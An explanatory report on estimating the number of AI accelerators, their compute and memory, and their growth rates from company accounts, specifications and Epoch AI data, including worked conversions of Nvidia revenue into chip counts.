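# Projecting AI hardware and memory growth from public data

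## What is being projected, and in what units

Projecting AI hardware means estimating how many AI chips exist, their combined capacity, and how fast both will grow. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Nobody keeps a public register of these chips, so projections rely on what companies publish for other reasons, mostly accounts for investors and specifications for buyers. Press reports, analysts' guesses, customs records and satellite pictures of buildings fill the gaps.

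Much of the public counting comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on the inputs to AI. According to its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five biggest designers had together delivered about 20 million of these chips by the last quarter of 2025. About half were Nvidia's, but they supplied more than 66% of the computing power because Nvidia's chips are on average more powerful than its rivals'. Forecasts of chip numbers, computing power and memory are therefore three different forecasts.

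### Inside the package

An AI chip, as sold, is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the computing. TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes nearly all advanced logic dies, mostly in Taiwan. It forms the circuits on 12-inch silicon discs called wafers, each of which yields dozens of usable dies for AI chips. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines for the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them.

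High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the logic die and consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the common working memory of computers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it and ship the stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the logic die in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). HBM is the most expensive component of the package, and Epoch AI judged that it was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

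The company whose name is on the chip usually makes none of these parts. Nvidia and AMD send their designs to TSMC. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC, so the best financial evidence for counting Google's chips is in Broadcom's accounts. Huawei is the main exception to the dependence on TSMC. US export controls cut off its access, and its Ascend chips come through a separate manufacturing chain.

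A count of "chips" can refer to logic dies or to the packages that contain them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. He was counting logic dies. Each Blackwell package holds two, so Epoch AI records his figure as 3 million GPUs. A reader who took Huang's figure as a count of packages would estimate Nvidia's output at twice its actual level.

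### Three quantities that grow apart

Three of a chip's specifications matter here. Operations per second measure how fast the logic die can do arithmetic. Memory capacity, in gigabytes (GB), measures how much data the HBM holds, which limits how large a model fits on a given number of chips. Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second (TB/s), measures how fast data can move between the HBM and the logic die.

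Because these numbers depend on different parts, a manufacturer can raise one without changing another. Nvidia's H200, the 2024 update of its H100, has the same peak rate of arithmetic as the H100 but more memory capacity and bandwidth. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of reference pages from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s for the H100 and 141 GB and 4.8 TB/s for the H200, an increase of 76% in capacity and 43% in bandwidth. The next generation's B200 has 180 GB and 8 TB/s, which is 28% more capacity and 67% more bandwidth than the H200.

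Bandwidth matters because a chip's arithmetic units sit idle when data reaches them too slowly. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, from memory. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* considers a model with 1.6 TB of parameters, one byte each, spread over 20 H100s. Each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 3.2 trillion operations, which the 20 chips can finish in about 0.05 milliseconds. Reading 1.6 TB at a combined 60 TB/s takes about 27 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are busy only about 0.2% of the time. Providers usually address this by serving many users together, so that each read of the parameters produces a token for each user. With these rounded figures, arithmetic and reading would take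 equally long at about 500 users.

Memory capacity is also a limit in this example. Twenty H100s hold 20 × 80 GB, or 1.6 TB, which the parameters fill completely. Each conversation also needs memory for the text so far, so a company serving 500 users at once would have to add chips for their memory, even though it didn't need their arithmetic units.

Researchers who model this work therefore describe hardware with several numbers. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) uses computing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, and the delay when chips must synchronize. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) uses arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, and the bandwidth and delay of the network between chips. The right balance among these numbers depends on the workload. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, differ substantially in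 how much computing they need for each byte they read.

### The H100-equivalent

To add up unlike chips, analysts need a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind many of the counts, defines it by peak dense 8-bit operations:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for the H100)

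"Dense" means the figure excludes the higher rates that manufacturers quote for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. "8-bit" is the length of the numbers in the calculation. Shorter numbers are less precise but need less storage and computation. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many dense 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

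The quarterly tables in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* give both units and H100e, so dividing H100e by units gives the ratio for other chips. An A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, counts as 0.32 H100e, and AMD's MI300X counts as 1.32. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules for China, counts as 0.15.

Converting chip counts to H100e changes comparisons considerably. In the first quarter of 2024, by the same estimates, Google received about 500,000 TPUs of two types and Nvidia shipped about 550,000 H100s and H200s, but Google's chips came to about 121,000 H100e, less than a quarter of Nvidia's total. The two measures also diverge within one product line as new models replace old ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% in number, to roughly 800,000, between the second and third quarters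 of 2026, and doubled in computing power, to 2 million H100e.

The choice of 8 bits is partly a convention. Epoch AI picked it because AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to run models and, at the major labs, to train them. Another length would usually give similar ratios, since a chip's peak rate tends to double when the length of the numbers halves.

What matters more for projections is that memory appears nowhere in the formula. An H100 and an H200 each count as one H100e. Go back to the model of 1.6 TB. Twelve H200s have room for it, where the same job takes 20 H100s. At their full published bandwidth, the 12 H200s would read through the parameters in about 28 milliseconds and the 20 H100s in about 24. For a single user, then, a group of chips that counts as 12 H100e does nearly the same work as a group that counts as 20. (For a very large batch of users, where arithmetic is the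 limit, the 20 would pull well ahead, and there the unit gives a fair comparison.)

The formula also omits the links between chips and everything else that separates a specification from performance in use. Epoch AI calls the unit "an imperfect proxy" but defends it as the most useful single number because AI chips exist to perform operations. That defense is reasonable for a measure of total arithmetic, but weaker for estimating how many users or agents the world's chips can serve. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Such an index depends on the workload its designer has in mind, though, so someone with a different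 workload needs the separate figures for operations, memory capacity and bandwidth.

### Shipments, stock and doubling times

Shipments are the chips that sellers deliver in a period, such as a quarter. The installed stock is all the chips delivered so far that still work. News reports often conflate the two, which can grow at quite different rates.

Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and that the amount added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. If the stock at the end of 2024 is 100, it reached 300 a year later, so 2025 added 200. The year before must have added 200 ÷ 2.7, or about 74, to a stock of only 26, so the stock nearly quadrupled in 2024. If additions grew 2.7-fold again in 2026, they would come to 540 and the stock would reach 840, 2.8 times its size a year earlier. When additions grow at a constant rate, the stock's growth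 slows each year toward that rate, so projecting the stock from its past growth rate will overestimate it.

Public estimates of the stock are in practice running totals of shipments. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, though some reach a working data center only later, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Leaving out retirements adds little error while shipments are growing fast. If shipments grow by a factor g every year, chips more than n years old make up a fraction 1/gⁿ of everything ever shipped. With g at 2.5, chips more than three years old are about 6% of the total, so the estimate would be only slightly too high even if all of them had been retired. With g at 1.5 they would be 30%, so the estimate would become less reliable soon after growth slowed.

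Analysts state growth either as a yearly factor or as a doubling time. A quantity that grows by a factor g per year has grown by g^(t/12) after t months. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

For g = 2.5, this is 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 9 months. For g = 3.3, it is 12 × 0.693 / 1.194, or about 7 months.

The two growth factors in circulation for AI chips, 3.3 and 2.5 a year, mostly describe different things, so the gap between them need not mean a disagreement or a slowdown. Epoch AI's measurement at the start of 2026 put the growth of total computing capacity since 2022 at a factor of 3.3 a year. The capacity that Epoch AI estimates chip companies add each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Confusing the two produces large errors in a projection, because three years of growth at 3.3 multiplies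 a quantity by 36, while three years at 2.5 multiplies it by less than 16.

### What companies publish and what they keep to themselves

Specifications are the easiest evidence to get, since chipmakers have to tell buyers what their chips can do. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* collects them for more than 180 processors, with gaps where chipmakers left out a specification.

Public companies publish their revenue, sometimes by line of business. Nvidia reports quarterly data-center revenue, split into computing and networking. TSMC reports how much of its wafer revenue comes from each generation of its manufacturing process. The largest buyers of AI chips, including Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, publish their capital expenditure, the money they spend on long-lived assets. That total covers buildings and power equipment as well as chips.

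Epoch AI notes that companies don't give exact sales for most chips and most periods. There are a few exceptions. In addition to the Blackwell figure, Huang gave one for the earlier Hopper generation, saying that Nvidia had shipped 4 million of those GPUs, also through October 2025 and outside China. Amazon has disclosed volumes for its Trainium2. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it receives. Nvidia does not regularly break down its sales by type of chip, and average selling prices have to come from press reports and analysts.

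The missing breakdown makes estimates of memory far more uncertain than estimates of computing power. For example, Huang's 4 million Hoppers were a mix of H100s and H200s in a proportion that Nvidia has never revealed. Their computing power is 4 million H100e whatever the mix, but their memory could be anywhere from 320 million GB, if all were H100s, to 564 million GB, if all were H200s. Neither extreme is plausible, since Nvidia sold plenty of both, but the total memory remains uncertain by tens of percent even though Nvidia has given the total number of chips.

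Public data on the supply chain is also incomplete. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry analysts' estimates of how many wafers a month the CoWoS lines can handle. Memory makers do not consistently report HBM revenue separately. Micron has given figures for some quarters, and SK Hynix has sometimes stated HBM's share of its DRAM revenue, but the rest has to be inferred.

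Because so much information is missing, a careful estimate is given as a range. For chip sales, Epoch AI gives 90% intervals where it can, which are ranges it believes have a 90% chance of containing the true number. In most of them, the top is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, whose reported revenue can be checked against Huang's totals, and least confident about Amazon. Evidence from outside company accounts provides further checks. Epoch AI tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, and uses customs records to estimate which countries the chips end up in.

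| Evidence | What it measures | What an analyst must still estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip specifications | Peak operations, memory capacity and bandwidth of one chip | Number of chips; performance in use |
| Revenue by line of business | Income from AI chips in a quarter | Mix of chip types; average selling price |
| Company statements of units | Chips shipped up to a given date | Mix within the total; later sales |
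| TSMC's revenue by process | Income from advanced logic wafers | Price per wafer; share used for AI chips |
| Memory makers' statements | HBM revenue in some quarters | Missing quarters; price per gigabyte |
| Buyers' capital expenditure | Spending on all long-lived assets | Share spent on chips |
| Satellite images and permits | Size and likely power capacity of data centers | Type and number of chips inside |
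| Customs records | Movement of hardware between countries | Chip types; where the chips finally run |

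## Published chip specifications: growth in compute and memory per chip

A specification describes one chip, but makers have published specifications for long enough to show how fast chips improve. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected them for 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centers between 2007 and 2025. They took most values from Nvidia's own documents and filled gaps from online databases. For each quantity they then fitted an exponential curve:

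Y = α × e^(βt)

Here Y is the quantity (memory capacity, for example) and t is the year of release. The natural logarithm of Y is a straight line in t with slope β, which ordinary regression can estimate. Y grows by a factor of e^β each year and doubles every ln(2)/β years.

| Quantity | All 102 GPUs | Best GPU of each year (18 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations per second | 62% a year; doubles in 1.43 years | 69%; 1.32 years |
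| Memory capacity | 23%; 3.29 years | 30%; 2.66 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23%; 3.41 years | 30%; 2.68 years |
| Release price | 15%; 5.03 years | 23%; 3.39 years |

The speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, or every 1.27 years counting the higher rate that newer chips reach on sparse data, in which at least two of every four numbers are zero. By either measure, memory took more than twice as long to double.

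The memory growth rates for the whole sample are too low for AI chips, because more than half of the 102 GPUs use GDDR, the cheaper memory found on graphics cards. Among the 47 with HBM, capacity grew by 32% a year and bandwidth by 27%. Those rates are a better starting point for projecting the next AI chip, but they are still only about half the rate for arithmetic.

### From the A100 to Rubin

Compute and memory per chip grew in uneven steps. The table below lists Nvidia's main AI chips from 2020 to 2026, when the Rubin generation began shipping. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the figures for the first four chips, and Nvidia's product page gives those for Rubin. The memory figures for the B300 are nominal.

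| Chip | Year | Dense 16-bit operations (trillion per second) | HBM (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Growth over the row above: arithmetic, capacity, bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 80 | 3.35 | 3.2×, 1.0×, 1.7× |
| H200 | 2024 | 990 | 141 | 4.8 | 1.0×, 1.8×, 1.4× |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 192 | 8.0 | 2.3×, 1.4×, 1.7× |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 288 | 8.0 | 1.0×, 1.5×, 1.0× |
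| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 1.8×, 1.0×, 2.4× |

Published memory capacities for the same chip can differ because some figures include all the memory in its stacks, while others include only what Nvidia's servers make available to programs. The B200 has 192 GB in its stacks and 180 GB available, which is the figure SemiAnalysis gives. The B300 has 288 GB in its stacks and about 270 GB available. Del Sozzo and colleagues use 192 GB for the B200 and 270 GB for the B300, which makes the increase 41%. Using the same measure for both chips gives 50%.

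From the A100 to the B200, arithmetic throughput rose about sevenfold, memory bandwidth fourfold and memory capacity 2.4-fold. This fits the usual account that memory grows more slowly than compute. Google's and Amazon's chips show the same order. Between Google's TPU v5p and TPU v7, according to Patel and Singh, 16-bit arithmetic throughput grew 5.0-fold, bandwidth 2.7-fold and capacity 2.0-fold. Between Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3, 8-bit arithmetic throughput grew 1.9-fold, bandwidth 1.7-fold and capacity 1.5-fold.

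When Rubin is included, whether arithmetic or bandwidth is growing faster depends on the first chip in the comparison. Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic grew 4.0-fold and bandwidth grew 5.7-fold. From the A100 to Rubin, arithmetic grew 12.8-fold and bandwidth grew 9.6-fold.

Measured growth in compute per chip also depends on the length of the numbers used. Peak rates usually double when the length halves, so Del Sozzo and colleagues thought 16-bit trends would also apply to shorter formats. Rubin, however, does 17,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, 4.4 times its 16-bit rate. It equals about 8.8 H100e by the standard 8-bit definition, but only about 4 by 16-bit rates. H100e totals will jump as Rubin replaces Blackwell, partly because the unit is defined by 8-bit rates.

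### How one chip removes a ceiling

A forecast can depend even more heavily on its last data point. *Democratizing AI* (Al Amin, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) fits a logistic curve to GPU memory from 2000 to 2025. A logistic curve grows almost exponentially at first, then levels off, in this case near 132 GB.

That result is strange, since the latest chip in their own data has 141 GB. It is also out of date, because AMD's MI300X had 192 GB in 2023, and by 2025 both AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B300 had 288 GB. Al Amin and colleagues compare their curve with guesses from two AI models, Gemini and GPT-4, of 192 GB by 2026 and perhaps 1 TB by 2030, but the MI300X had reached 192 GB three years before the guessed date.

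A rough refit needs only three of their milestones: 24 GB in 2015, 80 GB in 2020 and 141 GB in 2025. Capacity grew 3.3-fold in the first five years and 1.8-fold in the next five. A logistic curve through these points has a ceiling of about 171 GB. If the 2025 figure is 288 GB instead, the second growth factor becomes 3.6, larger than the first. The growth factor over equal periods always falls on a logistic curve, so no such curve passes through the three new points, and the refit gives no ceiling. An exponential from 24 GB in 2015 to 288 GB in 2025 grows by 28% a year and reaches about 1 TB in 2030.

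One chip has raised the 2030 forecast from under 171 GB to about 1,000 GB, but the higher forecast isn't very reliable either. Rubin kept the B300's 288 GB, so a fit made at the end of 2026 would already give a lower figure. Three data points are enough to show that the ceiling was an accident of the sample, but too few to predict future capacity.

Larger samples have the same problem in a milder form. Epoch AI's earlier studies estimated that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated 62%. Over five years, performance would grow by a factor of 4.7 at the lower rate and 11 at the higher. Epoch AI's sample had about 170 devices from many makers, and it tracked ordinary arithmetic units separately from Tensor Cores, the specialized matrix units that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues included only Nvidia's data-center GPUs and used the fastest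 unit on each. The narrower sample seems better for forecasting what large AI companies will buy, because it leaves out devices that few of them use. But its growth rate includes the one-time gain from the introduction of Tensor Cores.

### What distorts a datasheet trend

Tensor Cores are one of several changes that make a trend line fitted to datasheet figures steeper than the underlying progress. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit rates for the older chips. Adding 16-bit hardware and then Tensor Cores raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold within a few years.

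Changes in number format, sparsity and the number of dies per chip can account for much of the growth in published chip speeds. In the 2024 version of "Huang's law", named after Jensen Huang, Nvidia presented a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200, or 138% a year. But the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers in sparse data. If each halving of number length doubles the rate, the shorter format accounts for a factor of four. Sparsity and the B200's second die each account for another factor of two. Without these three changes, the gain is about 66-fold, or 69% a year.

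Anyone who can run a model in 4 bits benefits from shorter number formats, but this gain cannot continue for long because there are few bits left to remove.

Sparsity is harder to defend as progress, since the doubled rate applies only to data with zeros in the right pattern. It also causes mistakes when readers compare sparse figures with dense ones. NVIDIA's page for Rubin lists 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for inference (running a model) and 35,000 trillion for training, but that the first figure is sparse and the second dense is stated only in the footnotes. Patel and Singh note that the widely quoted 4-bit figure for Blackwell, 18,000 to 20,000 trillion, is also sparse and falls to about half that on dense data. Comparing Rubin's 50,000 with Blackwell's dense 9,000 or 10,000 would give at least a fivefold gain, while comparing the dense figures for both chips gives a gain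 of 3.5-fold to 3.9-fold.

The H200 has one large logic die and the B200 has two, but both count as one GPU. Per die, the B200 does 1,125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, only 14% more than the H200, and has less memory (96 GB against 141 GB) and less bandwidth (4 TB/s against 4.8 TB/s). Most of the B200's improvement over the H200 came from putting twice as much silicon in the package. TSMC has to make two dies for each B200, so a forecaster who extends the per-chip trend while assuming the same number of chips per wafer will overestimate supply.

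Chip specifications listed by release year run ahead of what most customers are installing. Datasheet studies assign the B200 to 2024, but according to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $7.7 billion on its main server version, the GB200, in the last quarter of that year, compared with $19.6 billion on H100s and H200s. Spending on the GB200 moved ahead only in the first quarter of 2025, with $19.8 billion against $8.7 billion.

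Finally, all of these figures are peak rates. Nvidia calculates them at a clock speed that a chip can hold only for short periods. The gap between peak and actual speed also differs between makers. AMD's MI300X has a peak of 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but Patel and Singh cite an independent test in which it reached about 620, slower than an H100, because AMD's software was less mature. This difference matters more when adding AMD's chips to Nvidia's than when measuring a trend within Nvidia's line.

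### What a dollar buys

A chip can also become faster simply because its maker builds a bigger and more expensive one. Dividing performance by price corrects for this. Epoch AI did so for 24 chips sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter, it divided the combined performance of all chips sold by the total that buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of a chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of the chip × units sold)

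Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Doing twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long therefore leaves performance unchanged, which removes most of the distortion from new number formats. The formula uses units sold, so it doesn't count a chip until someone buys it.

By this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers were still mostly getting H100s and H200s at nearly constant prices, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. A trend fitted in mid-2024 would have forecast near stagnation, and one fitted only to the following year would have been just as misleading in the other direction. The three years of data contain only one change of generation, so the interval probably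 understates the uncertainty about the next few years.

The prices are weaker evidence than the specifications. Most of these chips have no list price, and Epoch AI used one representative price for each, except for the H100/H200 line, whose yearly prices fall from $30,000 to $26,000. Nvidia's prices include its profit margin, while the prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. That is partly why Google's TPU v6e appears to offer about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. An outside buyer would probably see a smaller difference.

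Memory per dollar has improved much more slowly than compute per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues could find release prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs. From those prices, they estimated that 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 41% a year, memory capacity per dollar by 9% and bandwidth per dollar by 8%. At those rates, 16-bit performance per dollar doubles in about two years and memory capacity per dollar in about eight. A projection that applies the 41% rate to memory as well will greatly overestimate how much memory a budget can buy.

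### Announced and delivered

Nvidia announces its chips long before it sells them, so for the next year or two its announcements are better evidence than any trend line. In 2025 it announced Rubin for the second half of 2026, with 288 GB of HBM4 (the newest generation of stacked memory), 13 TB/s of bandwidth and 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, as Wccftech reported. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported that shipments started in August 2026, which was on schedule, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, confirmed that sales reached the expected $20 billion. Rubin's memory capacity and 4-bit rate also matched the announcement.

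Rubin's listed bandwidth rose from 13 TB/s to 22 TB/s in a table that Wccftech published earlier in 2026. In October, Schilling reported in *Für Vera Rubin* that Nvidia had lowered the memory speed it required, and the product page now lists 19.2 TB/s. Rubin has eight HBM4 stacks with 2,048 data connections each, so 13 TB/s needs about 6.3 billion bits per second on each connection, 22 TB/s needs 10.7 billion, and 19.2 TB/s needs 9.4 billion. The bandwidth figure seems easy to change because Nvidia can alter this speed late in development, depending on what the memory makers can deliver, without redesigning the package.

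For one generation ahead, Nvidia's roadmap is a better guide than a trend line. Applying two years of growth to the B200 of 2024, at the rates for the best GPU of each year, gives a 2026 chip with 6,400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 323 GB of memory and 13.4 TB/s of bandwidth. The compute figure is 60% too high, the capacity 12% too high and the bandwidth 30% too low. Nvidia's first roadmap was just as wrong on bandwidth but exactly right on capacity.

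Nvidia's roadmap has been a poor guide to chips two generations ahead. Nvidia planned Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, as a package with four logic dies and 1 TB of memory. *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) described a June 2026 report that Nvidia had dropped the four-die package because of manufacturing concerns. In July, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang insisted that the roadmap was intact, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) noted that he did not address rumors that the new Kyber racks would slip from 2027 to 2028.

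Nvidia then reportedly tested versions of Rubin Ultra with less memory. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) linked the change to a worsening shortage of HBM, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* put the smallest version at 192 GB. If that version has two dies, each would have 96 GB of memory, compared with about 256 GB in the original plan. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move from stacks of 12 DRAM layers to stacks of eight. If each layer holds the same amount, this cuts a stack's capacity by a third but leaves the number of connections, and therefore the possible bandwidth, unchanged.

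These are press reports about an unfinished product, and Nvidia may ship something else. Still, they point to a weakness in every capacity forecast above. Nvidia could build a chip with more memory, but if HBM is scarce, it may prefer to spread the available stacks over more chips. Memory per chip would then depend on HBM supply as much as on engineering, and it could fall while the number of chips rises.

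Published specifications don't show how many chips are made. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, reported in December 2026 that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs. A few days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion*, the bank Nomura had cut its estimate of Rubin-family units for 2026 by 19%, to 1.63 million, partly because of production constraints. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because a full year at 72,000 a month would come to only 864,000 GPUs, and Rubin had been shipping for just a few months. Nomura may be counting dies, or chips that have not yet reached a finished rack.

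## Company accounts: from reported revenue to chip counts

To count the chips that companies don't count in public, analysts usually work backward from money:

units sold = revenue from a chip ÷ average selling price of that chip

Companies seldom publish either figure on the right-hand side, so analysts have to estimate both. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the estimation method for each company in its chip sales database. The Nvidia model is the most detailed and the one outsiders can best check.

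### One quarter of Nvidia's sales

Converge Digest's *NVIDIA AI infrastructure buildout accelerates* reported that Nvidia's data-center revenue was $51.2 billion in the fiscal quarter from July 28 to October 26, 2025. Networking equipment, such as cables and switches, brought in $8.2 billion of that, according to a summary by VectorShift, which leaves $43.0 billion of what Nvidia calls compute revenue.

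Compute revenue includes some software and cloud rental, which came to about $2 billion in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of the total. At 97%, hardware revenue is $41.7 billion.

The next step is to split this revenue by chip type, using what Nvidia's executives say when presenting results. For example, they said Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025 and made up "nearly 70%" of compute revenue in the next quarter. For the October quarter, VectorShift reports that the GB300, the main server version of the B300, made up two-thirds of Blackwell revenue. The H20, Nvidia's chip for China, brought in only $50 million, according to TrendForce, so it can be ignored. Hopper's share was about 5%, judging by the unit estimates in Epoch AI's table.

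Dividing each chip's revenue by the low and high ends of Epoch AI's price range gives a range of units. The central figures use the geometric mean of the two prices.

| Chip | Revenue | Price per GPU | Units: central figure and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $2.1 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 82,000 (70,000–95,000) |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 355,000 (314,000–400,000) |
| B300 | $26.4 billion | $38,000–49,000 | 612,000 (539,000–695,000) |
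| Total | $41.7 billion | | 1.05 million (0.92–1.19 million) |

The range for the total assumes that all three prices are wrong in the same direction. That could easily happen, because any server parts included in the revenue would affect all three.

These chips come to about 2.5 million H100e (2.2 to 2.9 million). They carry about 250 million GB of HBM (220 to 290 million) and have a combined memory bandwidth of about 8 million TB/s. The B300s are 58% of the units but hold about 70% of the memory, so an error in the B300's share would affect the memory estimate more than the chip count.

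Finally, Epoch AI converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming that Nvidia sells the same number of chips every day. Of the 91 days in this fiscal quarter, 65 fall in July to September and 26 in October. Epoch AI's table has 180,066 B300s for those 26 days, and multiplying by 3.5 (91/26) gives 630,000 for the whole quarter, close to the 612,000 above. Adding the other chips, scaled the same way, brings the total to 1.05 million.

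Converting revenue to chip counts creates artificial jumps when a new chip is taking over. Epoch AI's estimates come to about 3,400 B300s a day in the fiscal quarter ending July 27, then double to 6,900 a day on July 28. Nvidia's actual sales must have risen more gradually, so the model probably puts too many B300s in August and too few in October. The error disappears over a full year, but it can distort a comparison of two neighboring quarters.

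### What the chips cost

Most AI chips have no list price, so Epoch AI works out a price range for each one from press reports, analysts' estimates and occasional remarks by executives.

| Chip | Price range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | $10,000–15,000 | Press reports from 2023 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | $27,000–35,000 in 2023; $25,000–32,000 in 2024; $22,000–30,000 in 2025 | Analysts; Huang's totals for revenue and units |
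| Nvidia H20 | $10,000–15,000 in 2024 | Press reports |
| Nvidia B200 | $33,000–42,000 | Prices of server racks; a remark by Huang |
| Nvidia B300 | $38,000–49,000 | The B200's price plus 10% to 20% |
| AMD MI300X | $10,000–15,000 | Analysts |
| Google TPU v6e | $3,400–5,000 | Cost of parts plus Broadcom's margin |
| Google TPU v7 | $9,800–14,700 | Cost of parts plus Broadcom's margin |

For the B200, Epoch AI compared three kinds of evidence. Huang said in March 2024 that the chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Adding up its parts gives a production cost of about $6,400, which at a gross margin of 75% to 80% implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000. Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs, so:

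price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The formula is very sensitive to the margin when margins are high. A chip sells for four times what it costs to make at a 75% margin, and for five times at 80%.

Most buyers, however, get Blackwell GPUs in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis estimated that a rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of that money pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately. Epoch AI settled on roughly $35,000 to $40,000 per GPU, then widened the range by $2,000 at each end, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled."

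Dividing the midpoint of each chip's price range by its memory gives about $180 per GB for the H200, $190 for the B200 and $150 for the B300. A dollar therefore bought the most memory on the B300 and slightly less on the B200 than on the H200, although the B200 provided far more computing power per dollar than the H200.

### Checking the model against Nvidia's count

Huang's totals provide a rare test of Epoch AI's model. He gave figures of 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells (counting packages) through October 2025, outside China, while the model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model's overall count is only 2% too low, at 6.84 million against 7 million, but it includes too many Hoppers and too few Blackwells. Because each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, the model underestimates computing power by more, about 7%.

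Nvidia's Hopper figure is weaker support for the model than it looks, because Epoch AI adjusted the model's prices to fit it. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, in January 2026 the team found a bug that had made the model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than they intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions, and the count ended up almost where it had started.

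The Blackwell figure is a better test, and the model missed it by 15%. If Huang rounded the figure, he probably rounded down, so the true gap may be larger. The gap also exceeds the model's stated uncertainty, since the upper ends of the 90% intervals for every quarter in Epoch AI's table add up to 2.97 million Blackwells, slightly short of 3 million. Those intervals are too narrow, at least for a new generation of chips.

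Huang also said that Hopper had brought in $100 billion, which works out to $25,000 per GPU for 4 million GPUs, but Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue assigns about $126 billion to Hopper. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million GPUs, too many to round to 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would be 4.2 million.

Epoch AI offers several explanations for the extra $26 billion:

- Huang may have rounded his figures heavily.
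- Some of the money may have paid for server parts.
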